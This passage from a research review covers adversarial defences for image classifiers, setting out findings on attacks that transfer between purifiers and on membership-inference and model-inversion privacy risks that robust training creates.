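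To look for a cause, Wang and colleagues added random changes to images and recorded which parts of each purifier's output still changed. These sensitive areas overlapped for every pair of purifiers. The researchers infer that a strong purifier leaves an attacker fewer areas to exploit, and that other purifiers tend to leave the same areas exposed.

The effect was much weaker among adversarially trained classifiers. Attacks made on one of four such networks fooled the other three only 5.8% of the time on average. This rate is low partly because the networks are robust, since even direct attacks on them succeeded only 14% to 42% of the time. Wang and colleagues suggest that these networks could also fail together if attacks improve.

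Wang and colleagues did not test GAN-based defences or robust datasets, or whether attacks transfer from one family of defences to another. A popular robust dataset could plausibly create the same risk, because every model trained on it would learn from the same altered images. Stevinson and colleagues found that strongly correlated data can lead separately trained networks to share nearly all their adversarial examples. Wang and colleagues recommend designing defences with different weaknesses, but do not try this.

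### Leaking the training data

Robust training can also make it easier to find out which images a network was trained on. *Privacy Risks of Securing Machine Learning Models against Adversarial Examples* (Song, Shokri and Mittal, 2019) studies membership inference, in which an attacker tries to work out whether a given example was in the training set. If the training data comes from one hospital's patients, membership reveals that someone was a patient there.

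One attack guesses that an image was in the training set if the network gives its correct label a confidence above some threshold. A second version turns the image into an adversarial example before measuring the confidence. This works well on robust networks because they are much more robust on the images they trained on than on other images. One adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network had 96.08% robust accuracy on its training images and 46.61% on test images.

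With equal numbers of training and test images, random guesses about whether an image came from the training set would be right 50% of the time. Song and colleagues were right 57.43% of the time for an ordinary CIFAR-10 network and 75.67% for the adversarially trained one. All six robust training methods they tested increased the risk. These figures are for a favourable case for the attacker, because Song and colleagues chose the threshold that gave the best accuracy. A real attacker would have to estimate the threshold, for example by training similar networks.

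*DeMem* (2024) concerns training examples with high memorisation scores, meaning that they strongly influence the network's output. It reports that adding its method to adversarial training improved privacy on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 while preserving robustness. That would make the privacy leak partly a fault of the training method rather than an unavoidable consequence of robustness.

Reducing memorisation may not stop a different attack, model inversion, which tries to reconstruct the training images. Torp, Smith and Breuer (2026) studied this in face-recognition networks in *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy*. The attack failed against a network that had to memorise almost the whole training set because its labels were randomly shuffled. It succeeded against networks trained on images with more than 97% of their pixels missing.

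They argue that robust features expose the faces. A robust feature tends to be visible to people, so reconstructing it reveals what someone looks like, whereas a non-robust feature can help identify a person without producing a recognisable picture. Among the existing privacy defences they examined, those that leaked less were more vulnerable to adversarial examples, and the relationship was nearly linear ($R^2 = 0.95$).

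To test the cause, Torp and colleagues reversed adversarial training so that a network learned to avoid robust features. A separate network then matched 6.5% of reconstructions to the right person, down from 84%, but the trained network became more vulnerable to adversarial examples. This is good evidence that non-robust features protect against reconstruction, though the experiment made networks less robust and did not measure how much a robust dataset would increase leakage.

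A robust dataset is designed to remove the non-robust features that gave this protection, so classifiers trained on it may be easier to invert. They may also be vulnerable to membership inference. The robust accuracy of Ilyas and colleagues' classifier was about 15 points higher on its training images than on test images rebuilt in the same way. This gap is smaller than in Song and colleagues' network, but an attacker might still be able to use it. Neither Song and colleagues nor Torp and colleagues tested robust datasets, AutoGAN or Minimax.

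Sharing the dataset may be a more direct privacy risk than sharing a classifier. Wu and colleagues' altered images start as copies of the originals, so if the originals were private photographs, publishing the altered versions could reveal them without any attack.

Putting a purifier in front of an existing classifier does not change what the classifier learned, so it avoids the leak caused by robust training. However, the purifier has its own training data, and Torp and colleagues cite work that extracted training data from diffusion models. A defender who trains a purifier on private images therefore has to protect the purifier as well.
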